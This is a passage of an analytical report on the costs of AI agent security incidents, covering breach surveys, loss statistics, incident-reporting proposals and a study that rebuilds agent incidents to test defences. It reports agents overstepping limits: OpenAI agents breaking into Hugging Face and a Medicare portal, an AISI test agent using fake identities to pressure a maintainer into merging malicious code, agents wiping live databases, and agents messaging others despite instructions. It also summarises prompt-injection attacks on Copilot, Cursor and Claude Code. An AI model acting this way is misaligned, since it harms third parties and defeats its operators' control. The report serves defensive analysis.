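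A different strength of the British government's breach survey is that it includes organisations that had no breaches. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Home Office, reports that 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the previous twelve months. Those businesses estimated the cost of their most disruptive breach or attack. The median estimate was £0, and only one in twenty exceeded £4,000.

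The £0 and $4.99 million figures come from surveys of different populations, so the gap between them doesn't mean that either survey is worthless. About half of the affected British businesses had experienced only phishing, and many of those attacks would have done no damage. Ponemon includes only organisations that had thousands of records compromised. The British figures also rely on self-reports and miss attacks that nobody noticed. But they are subject to an outside check that vendor surveys lack. The UK's statistics regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, published its *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* in March 2026.

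Calculating an expected loss requires the probability of a breach as well as its cost, and estimating that probability requires data that include unharmed organisations. IBM's study can't be used for this because every organisation in it had a breach. If a firm has a 1% chance of such a breach in a year, a cost of $4.99 million means an expected loss of $49,900. At 10%, the expected loss is $499,000. The 21% figure for AI incidents can't be used as the probability either, because it is a share of breached organisations, not of all organisations that use AI.

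The British survey's findings on AI mainly show how few businesses are prepared. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and only 24% of those had any security practices to manage its risks. The published summary gives no figure for losses from attacks on AI systems.

### How one large loss distorts an average

DSIT and the Home Office warn that very expensive incidents are rare and hard to measure in a survey of this size. Losses from security incidents are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases make up much of the total.

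Suppose that 100 firms each have one incident, and 99 of them lose $10,000 while one loses $10 million. The losses total $10.99 million, so the mean is $109,900, though no firm lost close to that amount. The median is $10,000. A manager who wants to know what a typical incident costs should look at the median, but a government estimating the total for the economy needs the mean, even though one firm accounts for 91% of the total in this example.

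Now suppose that a researcher can interview only 20 of the 100 firms, chosen at random. There is an 80% chance that the sample misses the unlucky firm and the average comes out at $10,000, and a 20% chance that it includes the firm and the average comes out at $509,500. Neither is close to the true mean. If the researcher scales the result up to an economy of 100,000 such firms, the estimated total will be either $1 billion or about $51 billion, when the right answer is about $11 billion.

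Ponemon excludes very large breaches, which makes its average steadier from year to year but also removes the cases that may account for most of the money lost. In the example, leaving out the one large loss would give a stable average of $10,000 and miss nine-tenths of the damage. IBM warns against using its cost per record to estimate the cost of a breach of millions of records.

Respondents' errors make survey figures even less reliable. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research point out in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011) that nobody can report a loss below zero, so nothing cancels out a large exaggeration. In their example, one person in a survey of 1,000 who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to a national estimate. In *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016), Sasha Romanosky used a database of recorded incidents instead of a survey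 and put the cost of a typical incident below $200,000. His study predates AI agents, but it shows how far the cost of a typical incident can be from an average in the millions.

The British survey's count of crimes is a real example of the same problem. Businesses that were victims of cyber crime experienced a median of three crimes in the year but a mean of 19. The government multiplies the mean by the number of victims to get 5.19 million crimes, whereas using the median would give about 800,000. The mean is the right choice for estimating a total, but most of that total comes from a minority of businesses that each reported a great many crimes.

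### No common form for reporting an agent incident

None of these surveys was designed to measure the total cost of AI exploits, so even the best of them can't provide a reliable figure. Adding their figures together would be worse, because a breach caused by a hijacked agent could appear in both IBM's and EY's, and most of the FBI's total doesn't belong in the sum.

A better total would have to start from records of individual incidents, which don't follow a common format. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a September paper that draws on 23 experts, finds that no security reporting standard exists for AI agents. Existing proposals cover either AI systems in general or agent incidents that had no attacker. Agents need their own reporting format because their failures usually develop over many steps. A report on an image classifier might need only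 one input and one output, but a report on an agent has to show what the agent read, what it remembered and which tools it used before the harm occurred.

The paper's proposed fields fall into three groups:

- the course of events, including all messages, the model's reasoning text, the data it read or changed, and how much autonomy it had on paper and in practice;
- the agent's powers, including the tools it could use and those it did use, its identity and credentials, and the chain of people or agents that delegated the task;
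- the arrangement of any sub-agents, both as designed and as it was during the incident, with the messages between them.

Several of these would have helped in the cases where the cause is disputed. For the Grok theft, a record of the delegation chain would have shown where the order to transfer the tokens came from. For Lobstar Wilde, the message history and memory would have let an outsider check Pash's account of the crash.

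The proposed form has no field for cost, though, so it would not produce a total even if everyone used it. To make a total possible, each report would also need to give the value lost before and after any recovery, the hours spent on repair, outsiders' losses, and how the reporter arrived at each number. It should state whether there was an attacker, so that researchers can separate exploits from accidents, and which known control was missing. Researchers would also need to know how many agents are in use, because fifty incidents a year would be a much worse record for a thousand agents than for ten million.

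Companies have reasons besides embarrassment to resist such detailed reports. The logs that explain an incident may contain customers' data and trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues raise the possibility that someone could attack a competitor just to force it to file a revealing report. A compromised agent might also alter its own logs. Some places have laws that require reporting, but those laws do not yet require these details.

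The paper cites European aviation, where the authorities remove names from incident reports and the rules protect people who file them from punishment. For AI agents, it recommends fixed categories instead of free text, each broad enough to contain many incidents, so that readers can't work out which company a report describes. Anonymity would be hardest to preserve for a rare, enormous loss, because the report may fit only one company, yet leaving the loss out could remove most of the total.

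## Who else pays, and do incidents slow the use of AI?

Even a complete record of victims' losses would leave out much of what AI incidents cost. Firms spend money on defence whether or not anyone attacks them, and AI agents can harm people who never chose to use one. Some firms may also give up useful work with AI because an incident at another company frightened them. The US government's warning about consumer confidence and adoption mostly concerns this last cost, which is the hardest to measure.

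### Direct losses, defence and lost use

For a single firm, the sum is

*net benefit = value of use − expected loss − security spending*

Suppose agents do work worth $2 million a year to a firm that has a 5% chance each year of an incident costing $5 million. Its expected loss is $250,000 a year. If it also spends $100,000 on security, its net benefit is $1.65 million.

Suppose a scare leads the managers to cut their use of agents by 20%. If the work they give up was as valuable as the rest, the firm loses $400,000 of value in a year, which is more than its expected loss. But agents that do less have fewer chances to cause harm. If the expected loss also falls by a fifth, the firm saves $50,000, so the scare costs it $350,000 overall.

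The example probably overstates the damage from the cut, since a sensible manager would take agents off the least valuable work first. It also compares the cost of lost use in a year with a scare to an average over good and bad years. To estimate the expected cost of lost use for the coming year, the firm should multiply the $400,000 by the chance of a scare. If only its own incidents can cause a scare, that chance is 5% and the expected cost is $20,000. Lost use becomes the larger item only if the yearly chance of a scare is above 62.5%.

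Lost use of AI therefore matters most if an incident at one firm scares others into using it less. If a $5 million incident led 100 such firms to cut back for a year, they would together lose $40 million of value, eight times the victim's loss.

A calculation for society as a whole would also subtract the expected harm to outsiders. Several incidents in 2026 illustrate what that harm can include.

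### Harm to outsiders

These incidents were all accidents, so they can't show how much exploits cost, but a hijacked agent could harm outsiders in the same ways.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no tampering with its public models. It was still checking whether the agents had reached partner or customer data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published six weeks later, adds that the agents gained credentials to Hugging Face's messaging platform and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

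Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace the exposed credentials, hire forensic specialists and report the break-in to the police. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity, which passed some of the work to people who had no connection with OpenAI's tests.

When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters unexpectedly blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. A smaller victim without suitable hardware might have had to pay people to read the log of more than 17,000 events.

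OpenAI reports that, besides the breach at Hugging Face, an agent took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, an AI cloud platform. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws.

The Australian government's costs came from a much smaller intrusion. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. It viewed non-public aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, but the portal held no individual private or financial data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. For comparison, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI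 agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier Australian breaches, including a 2024 attack on MediSecure, an electronic prescription service, that exposed the information of around 12.9 million people. The company eventually went into administration.

The official response was large for an incident with no known exposure of personal records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August but did not notify the agency responsible for Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. The company sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. Analysts investigated overnight, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. The government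 then set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it now has another argument for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected strongly to the delay and to the way OpenAI had reported the breach. Earlier notice would probably have reduced the expense, because investigators would not have had to reconstruct events that were nearly three months old.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer, who reviews changes to the project, to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI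 has found no resulting real-world harm.

The attempt still took up people's time. The maintainer had to examine a hostile contribution, and staff at GitHub, which hosted the project, helped AISI remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. If incidents like this make them more suspicious of strangers, honest newcomers will find it harder to contribute, and that loss won't appear in any company's accounts. AISI cautions that it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, so its test can't be used to estimate how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

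### When many firms share one component

Outsiders can also suffer because they depend on the same product as the victim. If 100 firms identical to the invented one each have a 5% chance of losing $5 million in a year, their combined expected loss is $25 million. If their incidents are independent, about five firms will have one in a typical year, and the chance that more than 15 do is well below one in a thousand. But if all 100 rely on one component that fails for everyone at once, they will on average lose nothing in 95 years out of 100 and $500 million in each of the other five.

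The average is the same in both cases, but correlated failures are much harder to prepare for. In most years, the 100 firms would see no sign that they were at risk. When the failure came, they would all need the same specialists in the same week, which would probably raise the cost of each repair.

AI agents depend on a small number of models and on some widely used libraries. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, based on the expense-management company's spending data, estimates that 43.8% of US businesses paid Anthropic for AI in August 2026. Dozens of agent frameworks also depend on the LiteLLM package.

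Firms that share a model will not necessarily fail together, because their agents have different permissions and an attacker using prompt injection has to get the hostile text in front of each one. A poisoned library is more likely to hit many firms at once because automated systems download it without further effort from the attacker. However, a large provider can fix a flaw for all its customers at once and can afford better security staff than most of them. Dependence on a few suppliers may therefore make incidents rarer for each firm but more likely to hit many firms together.

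Conventional software has already had failures of this kind. In June 2017 attackers hid the destructive program NotPetya in an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software widely used by companies in Ukraine. It spread through the internal networks of multinational companies with offices there, and the White House later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies at $5.4 billion.

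Each of those sums is thousands of times the $686,000 total for the AI incidents with known costs. They are a guide to how much a failure in a widely shared AI component could cost, but not to how likely one is. In both cases, the victims had let a supplier change software on their machines automatically. A firm that uses a model over the internet trusts its provider in a similar way, because the provider can change the model without the firm installing anything.

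### Developers' pauses

The clearest evidence that incidents slow AI down comes from the developers. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI quarantined the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the model mainly responsible and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. OpenAI describes both steps as part of its response to the incident, so there is little doubt that the breach caused them. The company is also using significantly more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning, which it could have used for training or for customers. AISI stopped all related evaluations after its own incident and disabled internal access to the most capable models.

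A delay mostly postpones the benefits of a new model, and customers can use the old one in the meantime. If a new model would raise the value of the invented firm's agents from $2 million to $2.4 million a year, a month's delay would cost the firm about $33,000. That is small for one firm, but the total across all of a developer's customers could be large. Part of that cost may be worth paying, because a pause that prevents a worse incident also reduces expected losses.

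These pauses affected research more than current use. OpenAI says the July events did not affect the functionality or availability of its products.

### Security as a barrier in surveys

Some businesses say that security concerns limit their use of AI. *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (Do, Sood and Johnston, 2026), written for the national statistics agency, reports that 13.4% of businesses named cybersecurity or privacy concerns as a barrier. This was the most common barrier, ahead of cost at 10.6%. Among businesses with at least 100 employees, 30.0% named it.

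The businesses that worry most about AI are often the ones that use it most. In Canada, 27.8% of businesses with at least 100 employees had used AI in the previous year, compared with 19.2% of all businesses. Information and cultural industries had both the highest rate of use, at 42.3%, and the highest rate of security or privacy concern, at 30.9%. Firms probably learn about the risks when they start using AI, while the 40% of Canadian businesses that consider AI irrelevant to their work have little reason to think about its security.

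European figures differ widely because they cover different groups of firms. According to Euronews (2026), 7.95% of European businesses say concerns about data protection and privacy keep them from using AI. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI), puts the share at 52.72% for 2025, up from 48.83% in 2024, but counts only EU firms that had considered AI and rejected it. The two sources would roughly agree if about 15% of all firms had done so.

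Privacy concerns also cover much more than exploits. A firm may fear that sending customer records to an AI provider would break data protection law even if no attacker ever accessed them, so better security might not change its decision about using AI.

The share of non-users that better security could win over is also limited. North Carolina's commerce department reports that about 22% of the state's businesses with no plans to use AI cite privacy or security concerns, while 63% say AI isn't applicable to their operations. Businesses could choose more than one reason, so some of the 22% would presumably still not use AI if they had no such concerns.

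Surveys about agents are no more consistent. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* ranks security and risk concerns as the top barrier to expanding the use of agents. But SecureWorld's *Agentic AI Adoption Gap Is a Security and Change Management Problem* describes another McKinsey survey from the same year, in which business leaders instead blamed change management and departments that work in isolation. Both groups could be describing the same delay. If an agent project waits six months because nobody knows who should approve its access to customer data, one manager may call that a security problem and another an organisational one.

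### Use has continued to rise

More firms are using AI, whatever they say about barriers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a US Census Bureau survey that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. TechInformed, citing a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, reports just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026. The increase seems to have come late in that period, since the US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the rate between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May.

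Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, from the use of AI in "producing goods or services" to its use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Any increase in reported use after that date may come partly from the new wording. Only about 10% of the businesses contacted answered the detailed AI questions, although that still produced roughly 117,000 responses.

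Business use of AI has risen faster in other countries. In Canada, the share of businesses using AI rose from 12.2% to 19.2% in a year. The UK's Office for National Statistics reports a rise from around 12% in September 2023 to around 35% in June 2026 among businesses with at least 10 employees.

Large companies are also expanding their use of agents, which are more relevant to this report than AI in general. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Large firms may be better able to pay for security, but they also have more money for the other things an agent project needs.

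Almost all of this growth came before the July breach. McKinsey's survey closed on 8 June, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes an exception, a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had attended the bank's training programme. The share using AI rose from 77% in 2025 to 86% in August 2026. These owners are not typical of US small businesses, and they answered before the Medicare incident became public.

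| Source | Group | Earlier share | Later share | Latest data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues, TechInformed | US firms using AI | 18% | Just over 21% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Do and colleagues | Canadian businesses using AI | 12.2% | 19.2% | 6 May 2026 |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Large organisations scaling agents | 27% | 40% | 8 June 2026 |
| ONS | UK businesses with 10 or more employees using AI | About 12% | About 35% | 28 June 2026 |
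| The Tribune | Goldman Sachs programme alumni using AI | 77% | 86% | 24 August 2026 |

Spending data from after the breach are less encouraging. Ramp reports that overall business adoption of AI slowed in August, while Anthropic extended its lead over OpenAI. OpenAI's security problems may not explain either change. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic had already overtaken OpenAI among Ramp's customers in April, with 34.4% of businesses to OpenAI's 32.3%. Overall adoption may have slowed because most businesses already use AI. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* says the share that do is approaching 100%, and growth has to slow near that limit. Ramp also changed its method in June, so the spring and August figures aren't directly comparable.

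AI adoption has slowed before without a major security incident as the obvious cause. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* describes one survey in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September. Replit's agent deleted a customer's database that July, but few of the people surveyed had probably heard of it, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the deletion caused the fall.

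### How to test whether incidents cause the slowdown

Incidents can discourage some firms from using AI even while incidents and adoption both rise, because adoption might have risen faster without them. If 19% of Canadian businesses use AI but 22% would have in a year with no incidents, incidents have reduced adoption even though the published figure went up.

Firms' own plans are a rough substitute for the missing comparison. TechInformed reports that in late 2025 just over 20% of US firms expected to be using AI within six months, and slightly more than that were using it in the second quarter of 2026. The LiteLLM theft and the Grok transfer happened in between, but use did not visibly fall short of what firms had expected. Firms have overestimated before, though. In 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by a quarter over six months, and it grew by 14%. Bonney and colleagues report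 that firms expect use to reach about 22% by autumn 2026. A clear shortfall would be a reason to look for an effect of the summer's incidents, but it wouldn't prove there was one.

The usual yes-or-no question about AI use also misses many of the effects. The invented firm gave up 20% of its agents' work, but it would answer "yes" both before and after the scare. ONS found that only 10% of UK businesses using AI describe their use as extensive, so use could grow or shrink a lot without changing the share of businesses that say they use AI.

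A better study would track spending on agents at two groups of firms before and after an incident. Suppose spending rises by 2% among customers of the affected product and by 10% among similar firms that use a rival. The difference of 8 percentage points estimates the incident's effect if spending in both groups was growing at the same rate beforehand. OpenAI and Anthropic customers would be a poor choice because their numbers were already moving in opposite directions in April. The comparison would also miss any fear that spread to the rival's customers, which the invented example suggests could be the larger part of the cost.

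The LiteLLM theft offers a cleaner test of whether incidents slow the use of AI. The poisoned versions were available for about 40 minutes, so it was largely chance whether a company's automated systems downloaded the package then or an hour later. Researchers could compare the later AI spending of firms that downloaded it during those 40 minutes with that of firms that downloaded it soon after. They would need to match firms that download packages equally often, because frequent downloaders were more likely to get a poisoned version. Ramp, which has card and bill payments from more than 70,000 US businesses, holds the kind of spending data such a study would need.

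That test would measure only how an incident affects its victims. To measure how it affects people who read about it, researchers could give an accurate account of an incident to a random half of a group of managers who were about to deploy an agent, then record what all of them did. The permissions each manager gave the agent would be the most useful outcome to record, because withholding access the task needs loses some of the agent's value, while withholding unneeded access makes the firm safer and loses almost none.

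## How many incidents would known design measures have prevented?

Nobody has counted how many incidents firms would have prevented by withholding unneeded access, so it is unclear how much safer this measure makes them. Part of the reason is that public accounts rarely describe the victim's safeguards. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent failures and attacks disclosed since 2022. For 390 of them, the sources do not show whether a safeguard held or failed, and none of the 487 establishes how much access the agent's tools had.

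Two papers address the question indirectly. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* tests defences on rebuilt incidents, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies the security principles that eleven attacks violated.

### Most of the recorded harm had no attacker

In the replication study, researchers at Texas A&M University built a system called ROGUE-AI. They began with 253 reports first published between January 2025 and October 2026 and verified 244. They kept the 199 in which the agent itself chose the harmful action and which they could rebuild without training a model. They excluded failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and cases in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted, so the catalogue leaves out many AI-enabled attacks.

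Of the 199 incidents, 72 caused harm in real use. Of those 72, 62 involved no attack on the agent and only 2 were prompt injections. Another 89 incidents were attacks that security researchers carried out on shipped products, and 76 of those were prompt injections. The remaining 38 came from vendors' own evaluations or from threat reports about attack campaigns. Prompt injection is therefore far more common in researchers' demonstrations than in the incidents that caused harm in real use.

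Data loss was the most common harm in real use, with 32 cases. In 23 of the 72 incidents, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, folder or recipient. Another 21 resulted from what the researchers call unchecked authority, meaning the agent took a drastic step for which a human process would have required a confirmation or a limit. Across the full catalogue, accidents rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while attacks rose only from 50 to 59. Wider use of agents or greater press interest in them could explain much of that increase.

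Attacks and accidents are more evenly split in the registry compiled by Kumar and colleagues, which contains 81 records in which a generative AI agent acted and a real party suffered harm. Attacks account for 44 records and failures with no adversary for 34, or 42%, compared with 86% in the Texas A&M catalogue. The registry goes back to 2022 and also counts misuse, in which the attacker may be the person operating the agent, so some of the 44 may be AI-enabled attacks rather than exploits. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which is a reason for some caution about how they chose and labelled cases.

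Other collections contain a disproportionate share of accidents because of how their cases were selected. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 problem reports from users of AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures, all from ordinary work. They rated 326 of these failures high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. Neither collection can show how common accidents are relative to attacks, but the 547 failures suggest that the 62 accidents in the Texas A&M catalogue are a small sample of a common problem.

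### Rebuilding an incident with and without its cause

A news report usually names a cause but gives no evidence that the incident would have gone differently without it. The Texas A&M researchers test the named cause by running agents in a rebuilt version of the incident and in a matched control. The control has the same task, tools and instructions, but not the hazard named as the cause.

In the rebuilt Replit deletion, for example, an agent has to fix a bug in a small application whose tests use the same database as the live site. An agent that runs the tests to check its work wipes the live records. In the matched control, the tests use a temporary database. After each session, a program checks the database for harm, because an agent's own account can't be trusted. The models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

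For any one model, the effect of the hazard is

*τ = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed)*

where *P* is the probability of harm in a session. GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and 1 of 549 without it, so its *τ* averaged about 18 percentage points. The researchers set the hazard themselves and try to change nothing else. A difference in harm therefore can't arise because the agents that met the hazard also happened to have harder tasks.

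That reasoning fails if the rebuild is faulty, so each rebuild must pass several checks before the main test. An agent scripted to be reckless must cause harm in the copy with the hazard and be unable to cause it in the control. A model from a different company checks whether an agent doing the task normally would run into the hazard. It also rejects any rule or pressure that is not in the original report.

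The researchers ran five models from four companies through 108 rebuilt incidents, three times in each condition. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of the sessions with the hazard, compared with at most 1% in the controls. The evidence was statistically significant for 32 of the 108 incidents. Another 23 produced some harm but did not reach statistical significance, 2 had no control, and 51 produced no harm. The study's overall success rate of 89% includes 39 of those 51, which the researchers reproduced later by using older or weaker models, giving the agent more time, or restoring missing details.

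Differences between the rebuilt incidents explain 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the five models explain only 2%. This favours changing an agent's surroundings over switching to a rival model of the same generation. Newer models may still help. The more recent Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 incidents that the researchers could run with it, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models.

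All five models caused more harm in accidents than in prompt injections. Recreations of twelve injection attacks on shipped products succeeded in only 2 of 180 sessions, although the hostile text often reached the model. That result is only limited reassurance, because the attack texts were already public and a real attacker could write new ones. Malicious add-ons were much more dangerous. The models caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions in which the user had asked the agent to install or use a hostile tool. Across all attack types, three of the five models did slightly worse with an attacker than without one.

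### What the defences stopped

The researchers also ran about half of the rebuilt incidents with defences taken from the original reports or from the vendors' later fixes. For some defences they added an adaptive attack. Adding up the results for the five models gives these totals:

| Kind of defence | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
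| Tool-layer checks | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Instructions and labels, such as a rule in the model's standing instructions or a marker around untrusted text, depend on the model to comply. Of the 26 harmful sessions, 21 came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which follow untrusted text more readily than the other models. The 40% figure under adaptive attack is weak evidence because each model had only three such sessions.

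Tool-layer checks are rules that ordinary software applies when the agent tries to use a tool, such as lists of permitted sites, spending caps and credentials with limited powers. They stopped most of the original harm but let through 28% under adaptive attack. That figure is an average, and the rate probably differs widely between types of check, because a check that tries to recognise forbidden actions can miss one, while an agent without the password for the live database can't use it however cleverly someone instructs it.

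One stronger check prevented harm when a tool's description changed after the user had approved it. When the approval applied to the tool's name, the agent caused harm in 15 of 16 sessions. When it applied to a hash of the description (a short code that changes whenever the text does), and software compared the hash at every use, the agent caused harm in 0 of 16. Checking at every use is an example of complete mediation, and it required no extra work from the user.

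The original hazards caused no harm when either confirmation or data-flow tracking, a form of information flow control, was in place. The confirmation tests were generous because the simulated user approved only actions that the task called for, while real people often click through such requests without reading them. The 135 sessions also come from five models each repeating a small number of incidents, so zero harm in them is weaker evidence than zero harm across 135 different incidents. Data-flow tracking did face adaptive attacks, and only Gemini and DeepSeek caused harm under them.

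The researchers tested each kind of defence on a different selection of incidents, so some of the gap between the 4% rate for tool-layer checks and the 13% rate for instructions may be due to differences between the incidents. The same problem affects any comparison with the 18% to 33% rates for undefended agents.

It also affects the measured cost of the defences, which is how often the agent still finished its task:

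| Model | No defence | With confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 94 of 234 (40%) | 7 of 27 (26%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 143 of 250 (57%) | 17 of 27 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 154 of 234 (66%) | 21 of 27 (78%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 120 of 234 (51%) | 21 of 27 (78%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 134 of 234 (57%) | 22 of 27 (81%) |

Only GPT-5.6-luna finished a smaller share of its tasks with confirmation. The researchers think the model probably stopped and waited for an answer, or the simulated user refused a step that the task needed. The model finished 18 of 27 tasks with data-flow tracking and 57 of 120 with tool-layer checks, so it did worst with confirmation. The tasks in the two columns differ, so the table does not show that confirmation makes the other four models more productive. The table also leaves out the time users spend approving actions, which may be the largest drawback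 of confirmation.

A separate experiment, modelled on the first stage of the Hugging Face incident, compared removing access to a shared message board with forbidding its use. The researchers gave 70 agents a task that half of them couldn't complete, because their decryption keys had gone to other agents. When a configuration file listed the board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for one. When the file listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 agents posted, even though the board was still running. In another run, the researchers told agents not to message other workers, and 39 of the 50 without a key still did. The researchers did not reproduce the later break-in, so the results support keeping shared services out of test environments but can't show that doing so would have protected Hugging Face.

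### Eleven attacks and the principles they violated

For each of eleven published attacks, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains which established principles the agent's design violated and what defence might have helped. The principles are least privilege, complete mediation, control of information flow, tamper resistance and the "human weak link". Tamper resistance means guarding against changes to the parts of a system that enforce its rules. The "human weak link" principle means designing for people who misunderstand a warning or choose a careless setting.

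| Attack | What the attacker could do | Principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Steal emails and other private data | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
| Devin, exposed ports | Read all the coding agent's files | Least privilege, information flow |
| ChatGPT memory | Receive the user's later conversations | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| Amp | Run commands on a developer's computer | Tamper resistance, information flow |
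| DeepSeek | Take over a user's account | Complete mediation, information flow |
| Terminal DiLLMa | Hijack a command-line window | Complete mediation, information flow |
| ChatGPT Operator | Copy personal details from a logged-in site | Information flow, human weak link |
| Devin, secret leaks | Steal passwords and keys | Least privilege, information flow |
| Cursor | Steal code secrets and cloud credentials | Least privilege, information flow |
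| Claude Code | Steal access keys | Least privilege, information flow |
| AI ClickFix | Run commands through an agent that operates a computer | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |

Poor control of information flow appears in all eleven attacks and excess privilege in six. The exact counts depend on judgement. The paper's discussion of the ChatGPT memory attack adds a violation of least privilege that its summary table omits, and its discussion of Cursor adds two more violated principles.

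This is weaker evidence of prevention than a controlled test. An expert who already knows how an attack worked can nearly always find a principle that the design violated, and a category that fits every case can't be used to separate the attacks a control would stop from those it wouldn't. The paper doesn't test its proposed defences, so it has no failure rate to compare with the 28% of sessions in which adaptive attacks got past tool-layer checks. It also examines only eleven attacks, all successful, so we can't tell from it whether many agents with the same excess privileges came to no harm, or whether attackers also succeeded against agents without them.

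The choice of cases is also narrow. Ten of the eleven come from Embrace The Red, the blog of security researcher Johann Rehberger, which is among the paper's listed affiliations. The blog is also the largest source in the registry that Kumar and colleagues compiled, supplying 75 of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted. None of those 75 involved realised harm.

Some of the proposed defences were easy to apply at the time. Amp's makers could have used file permissions, which operating systems have had for decades, to stop the agent from editing its own security settings. Anthropic could have left ping off the list of commands that Claude Code ran without approval. But according to the paper, its proposed defences for Copilot would give only incomplete protection, and the better defence for Operator is an open problem. Those two attacks may therefore not count as preventable.

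### From a successful defence to a preventable incident

The controlled tests also have a hindsight problem. The researchers took their defences from incident reports and later fixes, so whoever designed each defence already knew what had gone wrong. For example, telling the agent that the tests would wipe the live database, and what that would mean, helped cut harm to 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the incidents that had been hardest for it. Only someone who knew about the shared database could have written that warning. An operator who didn't know could still have repeated the general rule against making changes, but repeating a rule left harm at 67% to 80%.

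Using separate credentials requires less foresight. The operator only has to decide that an agent fixing a demonstration doesn't need access to live data, without predicting how the agent might damage it.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) finds that 19 of the 22 incidents it reviews involved an open outbound connection from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Blocking such connections is a familiar control, so this is some of the best evidence that developers could have prevented their own accidents. But the review doesn't compare those environments with similar ones where nothing happened. Blocking every route can also be difficult. In the Hugging Face incident, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, OpenAI had restricted direct connections, but a shared service for downloading software could still make requests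 on the agents' behalf.

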